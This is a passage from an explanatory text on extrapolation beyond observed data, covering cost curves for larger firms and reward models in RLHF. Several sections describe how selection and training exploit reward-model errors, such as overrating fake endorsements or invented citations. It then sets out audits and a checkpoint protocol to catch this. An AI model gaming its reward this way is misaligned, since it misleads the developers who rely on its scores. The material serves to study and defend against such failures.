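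In the cost example, the margin would be about 16% in logs for every firm, including the one at x = 4. A straight line that matches curve A gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.79, but if B is true, the average cost of such a firm is 0.92, which is above that interval. The method assumes that firms are exchangeable, and a firm 20 times the size of any other isn't exchangeable with the rest, so this miss isn't a failure of the method.

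Under covariate shift, the standard correction weights each held-out case by the ratio of how common such cases are in the new population to how common they are in the old one. It also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. If the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage. With 99 held-out cases of weight 1 each, the margin becomes infinite once the new case's weight exceeds 11.

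In the fake-endorsement example, training made answers with fake endorsements 100,000 times as common, so each has a weight of 100,000. A set of 9,999 held-out answers would almost certainly contain no such answers. The correct interval for an answer with a fake endorsement is infinite, which is useless as a prediction but accurately reflects the lack of evidence. In practice, analysts estimate the weights with a classifier and often cap them for stability. With a cap of 100, the interval becomes finite, even though none of the held-out answers has a fake endorsement. For inputs that never occurred in the old population, the true weight is infinite, and any finite estimate comes from the classifier's extrapolation.

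*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a conformal reward model with coverage guarantees and gives uncertain answers less influence in training. Selecting answers by score can undermine any such guarantee. In the one-in-a-thousand example, intervals could contain the true reward for 99.9% of the starting model's answers but miss it for 63% of the answers that best-of-1,000 selects.

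### Buying labels at the target

New outcomes from the target region are expensive, but a few can be worth more than thousands from elsewhere. For a formula that is linear in its coefficients, an analyst can calculate the value of a new observation before paying for it. Let h be the leverage of the possible new input z, and let c = tᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z, where t contains the terms of the formula at the target. Adding the observation reduces the target's leverage by

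c²/(1 + h).

The best input to buy has the largest reduction relative to its price. The table applies this rule to the quadratic fitted to 100 firms.

| Size of the added firm | Standard error of log average cost at x = 4 |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.53 |
| x = 0 | 0.53 |
| x = 1 | 0.52 |
| x = 2.5 | 0.24 |
| x = 4 | 0.10 |

Observing one firm at x = 4 helps as much as observing about 2,800 more firms between −1 and 1. It also gives direct evidence about cost at that size even if the quadratic is wrong, whereas the benefit of observing a firm at x = 2.5 depends on the quadratic holding at larger sizes. If the industry has no firm at x = 4, the closest substitute may be one in another country, but its technology and input prices may differ.

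The same calculation works for a reward model with known features if the difference between two answers' features replaces z. In the earlier example with four answers, using 25 comparisons of answers 2 and 3 instead of one cuts the chance that the model gives invented citations a positive weight from 27% to 0.7%.

Afrin and Shihab recount that, for neural reward models, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that labeling the answers on which an ensemble disagrees most worked no better than labeling random ones, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Labeling only the answers with the most disagreement would also miss errors that all the ensemble's members share. Some of the budget should therefore go to random answers from the current language model and some to the answers with the highest scores.

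In the one-in-a-thousand example, a judge who can recognize an overrated answer would have to read about 3,000 of the starting model's answers to have a 95% chance of finding one. Reading five of the answers that best-of-1,000 selects gives a 99% chance.

The labels also need a trustworthy source. Afrin and Shihab show that if an audit uses a single stronger model as the standard, independent noise in that model looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the audit uses two standards whose errors are independent, this noise drops out of the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. A human judge and a fact-checking program would be a better pair than two related language models, which may make the same mistakes.

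### A protocol for a larger firm

Suppose a regulator has data on the 100 firms from the two-curve example and must rule on a merger that would create a larger firm. A 10% error in average cost would change the ruling.

1. Write down the sizes, input prices and product mixes in question before fitting anything. Wolff's method likewise requires the analyst to set the region for forecasts in advance.
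2. Fit several forms that behave differently beyond the data. Keep those that fit about equally well and meet the regularity conditions all the way to the target.
3. Withhold the firms above x = 0.5, refit, and discard any form whose average error on them exceeds 10%. This tests predictions for firms up to 1.65 times the size of the largest used for fitting.
4. Refit the remaining forms to all the firms and find the size at which their predictions first differ by 10%. For curves A and B, this is 3.3 times the largest observed firm.
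5. If the merged firm would be larger than either limit, look for cost records from a firm at least that large.

The regulator should not rely on a single cost estimate for firms more than 1.65 times the size of the largest observed firm. Between 1.65 and 3.3 times, the range of the rival predictions is still a useful rough guide. Beyond 3.3 times, the ruling should rest on other evidence unless the regulator obtains new records. These limits are judgments rather than guarantees, since only the last step would detect a bend in the cost curve just past the largest firm.

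### A protocol for a reward model in training

For a reward model, the developer can buy new labels throughout training, so the protocol relies mainly on them.

1. Before training, check that trusted judges prefer the starting model's highest-scoring answers to its average ones. If they don't, fix the reward model first.
2. Set aside prompts for testing and save the starting model as the first trusted checkpoint.
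3. At regular intervals, generate 1,000 answers to these prompts and run a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. About ten alarms are normal. Twenty or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so they are a reason to do the next step immediately.
4. On a fixed schedule, whatever the detector shows, have judges compare 400 random pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from the last trusted checkpoint. Have them read the 50 highest-scoring answers separately.
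5. If the judges prefer the current model in at least 220 of the 400 pairs and find no new fault in the high-scoring answers, make it the new trusted checkpoint.

In 400 comparisons, 220 wins is two standard errors above an even split. If the current answers typically score one point higher than the old ones, the preference formula predicts about 292 wins. The developer should stop trusting the score if it has risen by that much and the judges prefer the current model in fewer than 220 pairs, even if quality hasn't visibly fallen. This rule will sometimes reject a small but real improvement. A second set of 400 comparisons can settle a close result.

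When the score fails this test, the developer should return to the last trusted checkpoint and refit the reward model with the new comparisons, holding some out to test the refitted model.
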